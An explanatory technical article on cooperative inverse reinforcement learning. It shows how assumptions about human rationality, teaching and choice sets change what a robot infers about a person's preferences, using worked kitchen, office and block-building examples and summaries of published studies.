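# How the human model shapes what cooperative inverse reinforcement learning infers about preferences

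## What does the robot observe, and what must it assume about the human?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person towards a goal only the person knows. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set it up as a game between a human and a robot who earn the same reward. At the start, the robot does not know what earns that reward and must learn it from what the human does. Later papers often call this an assistance game. "Robot" here means any artificial agent, with or without a body.

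In CIRL, the robot can infer a person's goal from her actions only if it assumes how goals affect actions. This assumption, the human model, gives the probability of each human action given the situation and the goal. Two robots that watch the same person but use different human models can end up with different beliefs about what she wants.

### States, actions and values

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen task small enough to follow by hand. A human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), but she cannot tell the robot which. At each step, she and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish she wants and 0 otherwise.

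The state is the situation at a given moment, here the count of each ingredient prepared so far. An action is a move available to a player. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The reward is the number the players earn at a step, and a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. The value V of a state is the total discounted reward a player can expect from that state onward.

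The action value, or Q-value, applies the same idea to a single move: the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. For one player acting alone,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where T gives the probability of each next state s′ and the sum runs over all of them. Preparing bread earns nothing by itself, yet for someone who wants a sandwich it has a high Q-value because it brings the sandwich closer. Most human models start from Q-values. A common one, the Boltzmann-rational model, has people choose better actions more often without always choosing the best.

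### From watching to playing

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns high reward. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm instead observes someone's behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and infers which reward function that behaviour would maximise.

A robot that watches people, learns their reward function and pursues it as its own can still end up with the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in this approach. The first is that a robot that learned from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee would try to get coffee for itself instead of helping them get it. The designer can easily fix this by making the robot's objective to maximise the human's reward.

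The other, more fundamental fault is that IRL treats the human as an expert who does her task while the robot passively observes. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what a button does or try making the coffee itself. IRL doesn't allow for any of this, so "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" replaces it with a game in which both the human and the robot act.

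### The definition of the game

A CIRL game has these parts:

- a set S of world states, which both players see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition distribution T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of the next state given the current one and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one and stays fixed throughout;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the same for both players;
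- a starting distribution over pairs of state and θ, known to both players, which gives the robot its initial belief;
- the discount factor γ.

The game starts with a first state and θ drawn from the starting distribution. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the reward, and then the game moves to the next state.

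The robot receives rewards but does not observe them. Its policy takes as input only the history of states and both players' actions. If it could observe its rewards, it could make a sandwich and check whether it had earned a point. Instead, everything it learns about θ, beyond what it knew at the start, comes from the human's actions.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated version in which the assistant sees the reward after responding to the human's action. Her preference may differ from round to round, but the assistant can learn by trial which responses to her actions bring high reward, without a belief about θ. They prove that the pair's average reward per round is at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have obtained, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible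 over many rounds. The proof still assumes that the human follows a particular learning algorithm. In the 2016 game the robot never sees the reward, so it relies much more on its assumption about the human.

The list of parts does not include a human policy. The game defines what the players can do and what rewards they receive, but the robot's designer has to get the human model from somewhere else.

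### Updating the belief

The robot holds a probability for each candidate θ. When the human takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(a | s, θ).

The last factor is the human model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, the robot rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), analyses the kitchen example with a human who acts as if she were alone and picks at random among the sensible opening moves. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread or meat, each with probability 1/2. If she wants soup, she starts with bread, meat or tomatoes, each with probability 1/3. Suppose the robot initially considers the two meals equally likely, and she prepares bread.

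- Sandwich: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- Soup: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

After rescaling, the robot assigns probability 3/5 to a sandwich and 2/5 to soup. If she had prepared tomatoes, which nobody puts in this sandwich, the probability of soup would have risen to 1 immediately.

With everything else unchanged, the robot could instead assume that a person who wants soup always starts with tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich always starts with bread, as someone trying to be understood might. Seeing the human start with bread would now raise the robot's belief that she wants a sandwich from 1/2 to 1. What the robot infers from her choice depends on what she would have done if she had wanted the other dish, which the robot never observes.

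### Three meanings of "observation model"

The literature uses this phrase for three different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used it in 2016 for the rule about who sees θ.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It receives observations instead, and an observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) added such a function to the assistance game, so that the human and the assistant may each see only part of the world. They pointed out that earlier analyses had assumed both see all of it.

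Finally there is the probability of a human action given the situation and θ, which is the human model and the subject here.

Malik and colleagues considered a human whose choices depend only on the state and her goal. The robot can then treat her as part of its environment. In a cooking task, the hidden state is the kitchen together with the recipe she has in mind, her actions are the robot's observations, and the human model is the observation function of the robot's POMDP.

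In a CIRL game, the human need not be that simple. She knows the robot draws conclusions from her actions, and she may choose them with that in mind. Suppose the robot plans to prepare meat now, then a second unit of bread if she answers with bread, or more tomatoes if she answers with tomatoes. A human who wants soup and foresees this has a reason to avoid bread. So the probability that she chooses bread when she wants soup depends on the robot's plan, and the robot's best plan depends on that probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write the human's policy as a function of the state, her goal and the robot's current belief, and note that the likelihood in the update comes from her entire policy. The update keeps its form, but P(a | s, θ) becomes P(a | s, b, θ), where b is the robot's belief before she acts.

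Malik and colleagues resolved this circularity by planning backwards from the last step. At each stage, the robot's later responses are already fixed, so they determine the human's Q-values, which in turn determine her action probabilities. The method works for any human model in which choices depend on those Q-values, whether the human chooses perfectly or noisily.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the designer still has to choose a model of the human. The game doesn't settle the choice, even though both players want the same thing, because there can be several best pairs of policies. Hadfield-Menell described a case in which two possible goals differ only in whether lava is good or bad. The human gives her demonstration in an area with no lava and more than one equally good route. The players could agree that one route means "lava is fine" and another means "avoid it", or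 the reverse. Both conventions are optimal, but they lead the robot to opposite conclusions from the same route. The robot can't tell from the game which convention a real person has in mind, if she has one.

### What the robot does with its belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies that depend on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ (the human's policy also uses θ, which she knows). The belief is a sufficient statistic, so the robot does not have to keep the full history of the interaction. The proof uses a hypothetical coordinator who sees whatever both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that says what to do for each possible θ. The human's only private information is θ, so the coordinator's problem is a POMDP in which each hidden state is just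 a world state paired with a value of θ.

The theorem applies to a belief computed from the policy that the human actually follows. If the robot computes its belief from a different policy and then discards the history, it loses the record that might have shown the mismatch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game in which the human demonstrates first and the robot then works alone. The robot can learn nothing more in the second phase, so its best policy there maximises reward for the *mean* of θ under its belief. In their example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out believing that all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The human can make two items in any mix, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

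Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is above 2/3. If she makes two staples, the robot's belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with mean 1/6, so it acts as though θ were 1/6. At that value, ninety staples are worth 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes ninety staples.

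The robot can average θ itself here because the reward is linear in θ. In the kitchen example, θ is a label, "sandwich" or "soup", and has no mean, so the robot averages the two reward functions, weighted by its belief in each.

### Three ways to get the goal wrong

The robot may have seen too little. After observing one piece of bread, a robot using the first kitchen model assigns probability 3/5 to the human wanting a sandwich. If she wants soup, the robot favors the wrong meal even though its model of her is correct. This error is due to chance in a small sample, and observing one tomato would correct it.

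More data does not help the robot distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. In the block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the human has one of two shapes in mind and does not care where it stands. Her first block is equally likely under both, so it does not change the robot's belief. Later blocks can separate the shapes, but some ties are permanent. If a human in the office just maximises the worth of her own two items, she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, and seeing that choice a thousand times does not change the relative probabilities of 0.10 and 0.49. The tie can lead the robot to a worse choice. Acting on a mean of 1/4, it makes ninety staples, which are worth 45.9 if the true θ is 0.49, while the even batch would have been worth 50. The missing property is called identifiability, meaning that unlimited data would single out one θ if the human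 model were correct. Hadfield-Menell noted that a learner can recover physical facts about the environment from enough data, but cannot recover goals without some assumption about how they produce behaviour.

That assumption can be false, which is called misspecification. For example, the earlier robot, which expects every soup-lover to start with tomatoes, might meet a human who wants soup but starts with bread. Its belief that she wants soup then drops to zero, and no later action can raise it, because each update multiplies the existing belief. If she reaches for tomatoes next, and the robot is sure that nobody making a sandwich would, the update divides zero by zero. A less rigid model would avoid that breakdown but could still favour the wrong dish.

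The robot's list of possible goals can also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell studied a robot whose possible reward functions omitted a feature the person cared about. In that case, there may be no θ on the robot's list that explains her actual choices. He showed that such a robot keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability, even with infinite data.

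## How does the assumed degree of rationality change what an action reveals?

In the kitchen example, the robot raised its belief in a sandwich to 3/5 after seeing bread because it assumed that the human never starts with an ingredient her dish doesn't need. Real cooks make mistakes, and a robot that allows for them draws different conclusions from the same first action. The size of the difference depends on which mistakes the robot expects and how often it expects them.

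### Three models of one cook

A literal human pursues her goal and does not choose actions to teach the robot. The strictest model of her is perfect optimality, in which she picks at random among the actions with the highest Q-value and never takes any other:

P(a | s, θ) = 1/n if a is one of the n best actions, and 0 otherwise.

A Boltzmann-rational human can take any action, but better ones are more likely:

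P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours better actions. An action worth 1 more than another is exp(β) times as likely.

The Q-values in this formula usually assume that she will act perfectly from the next step on, even though she is noisy now. The maximum causal entropy model removes that inconsistency. It describes the most random behaviour that still earns a given expected reward, when each choice can depend only on what has happened so far. The formula keeps the Boltzmann shape but uses "soft" values:

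Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_soft(s, a))

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)))

The soft value of a state is higher when the state leaves her many good ways to continue.

Suppose the human cooks alone. Each move adds bread, meat or tomatoes, and she has exactly as many moves as her dish needs, so one wrong ingredient ruins it. Finishing the dish earns a reward of 1, with no discounting. The robot initially considers the two dishes equally likely, β is 3, and she adds bread first.

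- Perfect optimality gives the earlier result of 3/5, or 0.60.
- Under Boltzmann rationality, bread and meat each have a Q-value of 1 for a sandwich and tomatoes have 0. Bread then has probability e³/(2e³ + 1), or 0.49. For soup, all three openings are equally good, so bread has probability 1/3, and belief in a sandwich rises to 0.59.
- Under maximum causal entropy, the possible orders of ingredients matter. Of the 27 orders of three ingredients, three make a sandwich, and two of those start with bread. Bread therefore has probability (2e³ + 7)/(3e³ + 24), or 0.56. Of the 81 orders of four, twelve make soup but only three of those start with bread, which gives 0.27. Belief in a sandwich rises to 0.67.

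The same calculation for tomatoes separates the models further.

| Human model (β = 3) | Belief in sandwich after bread | Belief in soup after tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Under maximum causal entropy, the human may also make mistakes at any later move. Bread is therefore a better start to a sandwich than meat, because it leaves two ways to finish instead of one. Opening with tomatoes lowers her expected reward less than in the Boltzmann model, since she might have ruined the sandwich later anyway, so it is weaker evidence that she doesn't want that sandwich.

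### Too little noise and too much

When β is 0, the human is equally likely to choose any ingredient, regardless of what she wants, so the robot learns nothing from her choice. As β grows, each action changes the robot's beliefs about her preferences more, even when the action is a mistake.

Suppose she makes a sandwich every day, and one morning she starts with tomatoes by accident. In the Boltzmann model with β = 3, that slip multiplies the odds that she wants soup by about 14, and cancelling it takes seven days on which she starts with bread or meat. With β = 10, the slip multiplies the odds by nearly 15,000, and cancelling it takes 24 such days. If the model assumes she is perfectly optimal, no number of such days can cancel it.

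A very high β also makes different goals look alike. The perfect maximiser in the office makes two staples whether θ is 0.10 or 0.49. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 3 makes two staples 91 per cent of the time if θ is 0.10, but only 35 per cent of the time if θ is 0.49, because the three options are then worth almost the same to her. The robot can therefore learn how much she prefers her best option from how often she deviates from it.

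Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for the best setting of the rationality parameter, which they call λ, in a simulated navigation task. The robot watched a simulated human move around a two-dimensional grid, then started from a random position and collected reward alone. Each cell's reward was a weighted sum of known features, and the robot inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann formula to whole paths. The simulated human chose a path to inform the robot instead of heading straight for the best cell.

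"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" measured regret, the reward the robot would have earned if it had known θ minus what it did earn. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value of λ, which sets how rational the robot assumes the human is. When λ is near zero, the robot expects the same random wandering under every θ. At very high values, it expects only the best path, which many values of θ share. The experiment shows that a robot can learn less from a helpful demonstrator if it assumes she is perfect. It doesn't show which λ fits people, because no real person took part and the human's path was designed for a robot that used this kind of inference.

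*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also gives a reason to expect people to be noisy in roughly this way. It derives the Boltzmann formula from a person who settles for "good enough". If the robot knows only that her choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes nothing further. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

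The robot could instead infer β along with the goal. Steinhardt and Evans tried this on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. After six days of waiting, the robot was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she did the task, the robot's estimate of how much she cared returned to about where it had started, because the robot now attributed her behaviour over all nine days to a high level of noise. Alice's behaviour was regular, but the model could represent delay only as indifference or randomness.

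### Rewards in different units

Only the product of β and the reward enters the Boltzmann formula. If the designer scores a finished meal as 10 instead of 1, the best way to cook it stays the same, but β = 3 has the effect that β = 30 had before. The probability that someone who wants a sandwich starts with tomatoes falls from about 1 in 41 to about 1 in 21 trillion.

For the same reason, the robot can't distinguish a weak preference from careless execution. A clumsy person who cares a lot about what she eats for lunch can behave exactly like a careful person who hardly cares. If the robot fixes β in advance, it will mistake clumsiness for indifference.

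### Counting the same option twice

The formula's predictions also depend on how the designer divides up the options. Suppose the action list has separate entries for chopped and sliced tomatoes, which are equally good in soup. With β = 3, the predicted chance that someone who wants soup starts with bread falls from 1/3 to 1/4. After seeing bread, the robot therefore assigns a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.59 to the person wanting a sandwich, although nothing about the person has changed.

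The problem is worse for movement, where there is a continuous range of nearly identical paths. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more equally good routes on the right lowers the probability of going left to 0.25.

Their remedy, LESS, divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

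P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / (total similarity of all paths to this one).

Two paths count as less similar the more they differ in features such as length or closeness to an obstacle. Three nearly identical paths then together get roughly the weight of one.

Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 77 people. One group chose between a left and a right route, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other 37 people chose between one left route and three similar right ones, and 41 per cent went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23 per cent and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although with 37 people the test could easily have missed a modest error in the latter. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes.

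A robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstrated path with many similar alternatives, because the model gives that path a low probability even under the true goal. It learns too much from a path with few similar alternatives. LESS corrects for this similarity between paths. In simulations, inference was more accurate when the robot used whichever of the two models had generated the behaviour.

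Results with a real robot arm were mixed. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop. The robot couldn't list every possible path, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the robot learned from one demonstration in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent beliefs than Boltzmann across samples of up to 100 paths, but not across larger samples. When the robot pooled all twelve demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the study could measure consistency but not accuracy.

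### Comparisons and corrections as choices

People can also say which of two behaviours they prefer, push a robot's arm aside or switch the robot off. Jeon and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann formula can handle all of these if the designer specifies two things. One is the choice set, the options the person could have picked. The other is a grounding function ψ, which turns each option into a robot trajectory, meaning a full course of behaviour, so that the reward function can score it. Then

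P(c | θ) ∝ exp(β · R(ψ(c); θ)).

In a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories shown, and the grounding function ψ leaves them unchanged. In a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given. ψ smoothly bends the robot's planned path through the point where the push moved it, and the robot infers what would make the person prefer that path to the ones other pushes would have produced. When the person switches the robot off, the options are switching it off, which corresponds to the robot staying where it is, and leaving it alone, which corresponds to the robot carrying on as planned.

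As β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen trajectory must score at least as high as every alternative. When β is finite, the robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind.

What a choice reveals depends on the available alternatives. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot must reach a goal without dirtying a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, her answer reveals something about her preferences regarding the rug but nothing about how much she values the goal. Demonstrating the path she chose would reveal something about both, because she could have demonstrated a path that stopped short of the goal.

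For demonstrations, the robot has to guess which options the human considered (the choice set). Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulated gridworlds, many wrong choice sets did no harm, and median regret was zero for every type of error. The worst results came when the robot's choice set included the best option but the human's did not, and the human's included options that the robot's lacked. In the extreme case, the human's choice was the worst option in the robot's set for her true goal, and the robot moved towards the opposite of what she wanted.

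### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Even with the right choice set and the right β, the robot has to know what people are scoring. Most work on comparisons assumes that a person adds up the rewards within each short clip of behaviour, or segment, and tends to prefer the larger sum:

P(segment 1 preferred) = logistic(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β = 1. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how good the decisions were. The regret of a segment is the total value its actions gave up compared with the best available ones,

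regret = Σ (V(s) − Q(s, a)),

where V and Q assume optimal behaviour afterwards. The person tends to prefer the segment with less regret:

P(segment 1 preferred) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

A robot on a grid gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so someone who adds up rewards has no preference. Each step away wastes two moves, one to take it and one to undo it, so the second segment has a regret of 4 and the first has none. Someone who judges by regret prefers the first with probability 0.98.

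Suppose a person keeps preferring the segment that approaches the goal. A robot that assumes she chooses by regret can explain this with the true reward, −1 per step. A robot that assumes she chooses by summed reward would expect her to be indifferent under the true reward, so it has to conclude that steps towards the goal earn 2 more than steps away, for example 0 and −2. These values are the optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when a robot treats them as the reward.

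With exactly those rewards, the robot still walks to the goal on this grid. But adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change how segments of equal length compare, so rewards of 2 and 0 fit the person's answers equally well. A robot with those rewards does best by stepping back and forth forever, earning 2 on each return step, instead of reaching the goal.

Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge segments by regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. This can fail if people judge by summed reward. One reason is that the comparisons may not reveal a constant added to every reward. Another is that choices made without error show which segment is better but not by how much. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10, and the safe option is worth 0. A person who compares summed rewards without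 error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

### Which model fits people?

Knox and colleagues then tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who had learned the rewards in a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. They fitted the reward scale separately for each model so that the choice of units would not affect the result. Regret fitted the answers better than summed reward, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing 50:50. An error of 0.57 is roughly what a model would get by giving each recorded answer a probability of 57 per cent, and an error of 0.62 corresponds to about 54 per cent.

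The difference mattered more for learning. With small sets of comparisons, the robot reached near-optimal behaviour more often if it assumed regret than if it assumed summed reward. With large sets, both assumptions worked. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise did worse than acting at random.

The regret model requires people to recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. How the researcher asks may also matter. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judged without changing the rewards they had learned. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commonly learns a reward function from comparisons like these.) Showing people each segment's regret or summed reward, or training them to calculate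 it, moved their answers towards the corresponding model.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret. These groups had nine people each, so the study could have missed a small effect. Answers may also have had less room to shift, because they already tended to follow regret without any training.

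A better fit between the person and the model did not always help the robot. Ten people trained to judge by summed reward gave answers that matched the summed-reward model much more closely than an untrained group's did. Yet a robot that assumed this model learned worse reward functions from the trained group, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the model's identifiability problems.

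## Should the robot read actions as deliberate teaching?

The person in the previous section cooks as if nobody were learning from her. But in CIRL, she knows that the robot is learning, and she gets more reward if it learns well. She therefore has a reason to choose her actions partly to inform the robot, and a human who does this is called pedagogic. A pragmatic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic, while a literal robot assumes that she is only pursuing her goal.

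### Why an expert stops acting like one

The office game from the first section shows why the human has a reason to teach. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose the robot expects an expert who maximises the worth of her own two items. As before, it responds to two staples by making ninety staples, and it likewise responds to two paperclips by making ninety paperclips. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is exactly 1/2, because such an expert would not do so at any other value. It then makes fifty of each, which are worth 50, while ninety of either kind would be worth 45. Together, these choices are the robot's best response, the policy that yields the most value given how she behaves.

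Now put a human with θ = 0.49 in front of this robot.

| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert would make two staples. By making one of each she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 from the robot's batch.

The same sum gives the θ at which she should switch from two staples to one of each. Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 for any θ. The two values are equal when 1 − θ = 51/92, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips at 51/92. If she cared only about the robot's batch, she would first switch at 4/9, or about 0.444, so her own two items move the threshold only slightly.

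Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this game to prove that expert demonstration is not always a best response to a robot that expects it. The robot's three responses are still best when the human switches at 41/92, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Teaching raises the total, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to about 69.3, because the human acts differently for only about 11 per cent of those values.

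The robot's model of the human is wrong in this example, but the error does no harm. When the human makes one of each item, the literal robot concludes that θ is exactly 1/2, although the true value is 0.49. Believing θ is 1/2 still leads the robot to make the right batch.

Teaching also helped a literal robot in simulation. In the navigation task from the previous section, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two simulated demonstrators on 500 random reward functions. The expert went straight to the best cell and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that cell was. The instructive demonstrator also visited other areas of high reward. The robot interpreted both demonstrators' paths the same way and had less regret after the instructive ones. But the algorithm that chose the instructive paths used an exact model of how the robot would interpret them, which a real person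 would not have.

### Planning with a human who anticipates the robot

The robot can allow for teaching by using Malik and colleagues' backward planning method, described in the first section. Their method changes the Bellman update, which calculates a plan's value from the values of what follows it.

A robot plan σ consists of an action a_R to take now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each thing the human might do. Let α_σ(s, θ) be the value of plan σ in state s when her goal is θ. If the robot has already valued the follow-up plans, it can compute what each action is worth to her:

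Q_H(s, a_H, σ; θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α_v(a_H)(s′, θ),

where the sum runs over next states. The value of the whole plan is then

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) · Q_H(s, a_H, σ; θ),

where the sum runs over her actions and π_H is the human model. If she chooses perfectly, the sum reduces to the largest Q_H. If she is Boltzmann-rational, π_H is the formula from the previous section applied to these Q-values. Any other rule that turns Q-values into probabilities will also do. The robot then uses the same π_H to update its belief when she acts.

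Q_H includes the robot's later responses, so an action that helps the robot understand the human has a higher Q-value, and she is more likely to take it. The model therefore does not need to specify teaching separately, but it assumes that she can foresee how the robot will respond to each action.

The update also needs much less computation than the earlier method, which searched over every rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With four actions and four recipes, there are 256 such rules to combine with each robot action. The new update computes the human's response directly. In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, exact planning took about 395 seconds with the old method and 0.11 seconds with the new one. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory.

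### What teaching adds in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues could solve larger games, which let them examine the best pairs of human and robot policies. In one game with the sandwich and the soup, the robot adds meat first. A literal human may respond with an ingredient that both dishes need, which leaves the robot unsure which one she wants. In the optimal solution, she picks tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a move, but the robot can't mistake it for a request for soup. In games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while a literal human and a literal robot failed up to half the time.

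*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had found a similar gap in a kitchen with four recipes. The human is Boltzmann-rational and takes the robot's belief into account, and the robot interprets her actions on that assumption. In one example, she wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot that sees the same actions never infers this.

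The benefit depended on how reliably she chose:

| Human's rationality | Literal pair | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

These success rates come from changing both players at once, so they don't show how much of the gain is due to the robot's interpretation. Several conventions can also be consistent, as in the lava example from the first section, and Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle on the most obvious one.

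Malik and colleagues varied the robot's model of the human separately from the human's actual behavior, in a kitchen game with three ingredients and four recipes. They trained robots on four human models and paired each robot with four simulated humans. The figures are the share of games in which the pair made the right dish.

| Actual human | Robot expects perfect pedagogic human | Noisy pedagogic | Perfect literal | Noisy literal |
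|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pedagogic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.754 |
| Noisy pedagogic | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 |
| Perfect literal | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Noisy literal | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 |

With a noisy literal human, the robot that expected such a human succeeded in 48.4% of games, while the robot that expected a perfect pedagogic human succeeded in 35.7%. But the perfect literal human did slightly better with a robot that expected her to teach than with the robot built for her. A true best response does at least as well on average as any other policy, so that difference probably comes from chance or imperfect planning.

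Success depended much more on the human's behaviour than on the robot's assumption about it. Averaged over the four robots, the success rate fell from 0.94 with the perfect pedagogic human to 0.41 with the noisy literal one. Averaged over the four humans, it ranged only from 0.66 to 0.77 across robots. The robot that expected a noisy literal human had the lowest average, and it failed in about a quarter of its games with humans who were trying to teach it.

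Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a pragmatic and a literal virtual robot. Overall, participants succeeded only marginally more often with the pragmatic robot (p = 0.08), but they succeeded clearly more often with it when there were five recipes, the largest number tried. Ten of the 12 preferred the pragmatic robot. The researchers had told participants which robot would interpret their actions as teaching, so the study does not show that people teach without being prompted, although many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots.

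### A literal robot that nobody can correct

So far, the literal robot has been slower or less accurate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a case in which nothing the human does will get the literal robot to do what she wants.

Their block-building game starts with two stacked blocks. The human adds one block, then the robot adds one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong block subtracts 1.

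A perfect literal human who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants the wide shape. After she places a block at the side, a literal robot's belief becomes

b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · 1/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

The robot adds its own block at the side only if its belief that she wants the wide shape, now 2b/(1 + b), is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and she wants the wide shape. If she places her block at the side, the robot's belief rises only to 1/3, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top, the robot is certain she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Assuming she is more rational does not help, because 2b/(1 + b) is already the limit as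 β goes to infinity.

Pragmatic reading removes this ceiling. The robot imagines a human who is thinking about how a slightly noisy literal robot would respond to her. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the imagined robot, it would answer a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. Her two moves are then worth:

| Her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
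|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

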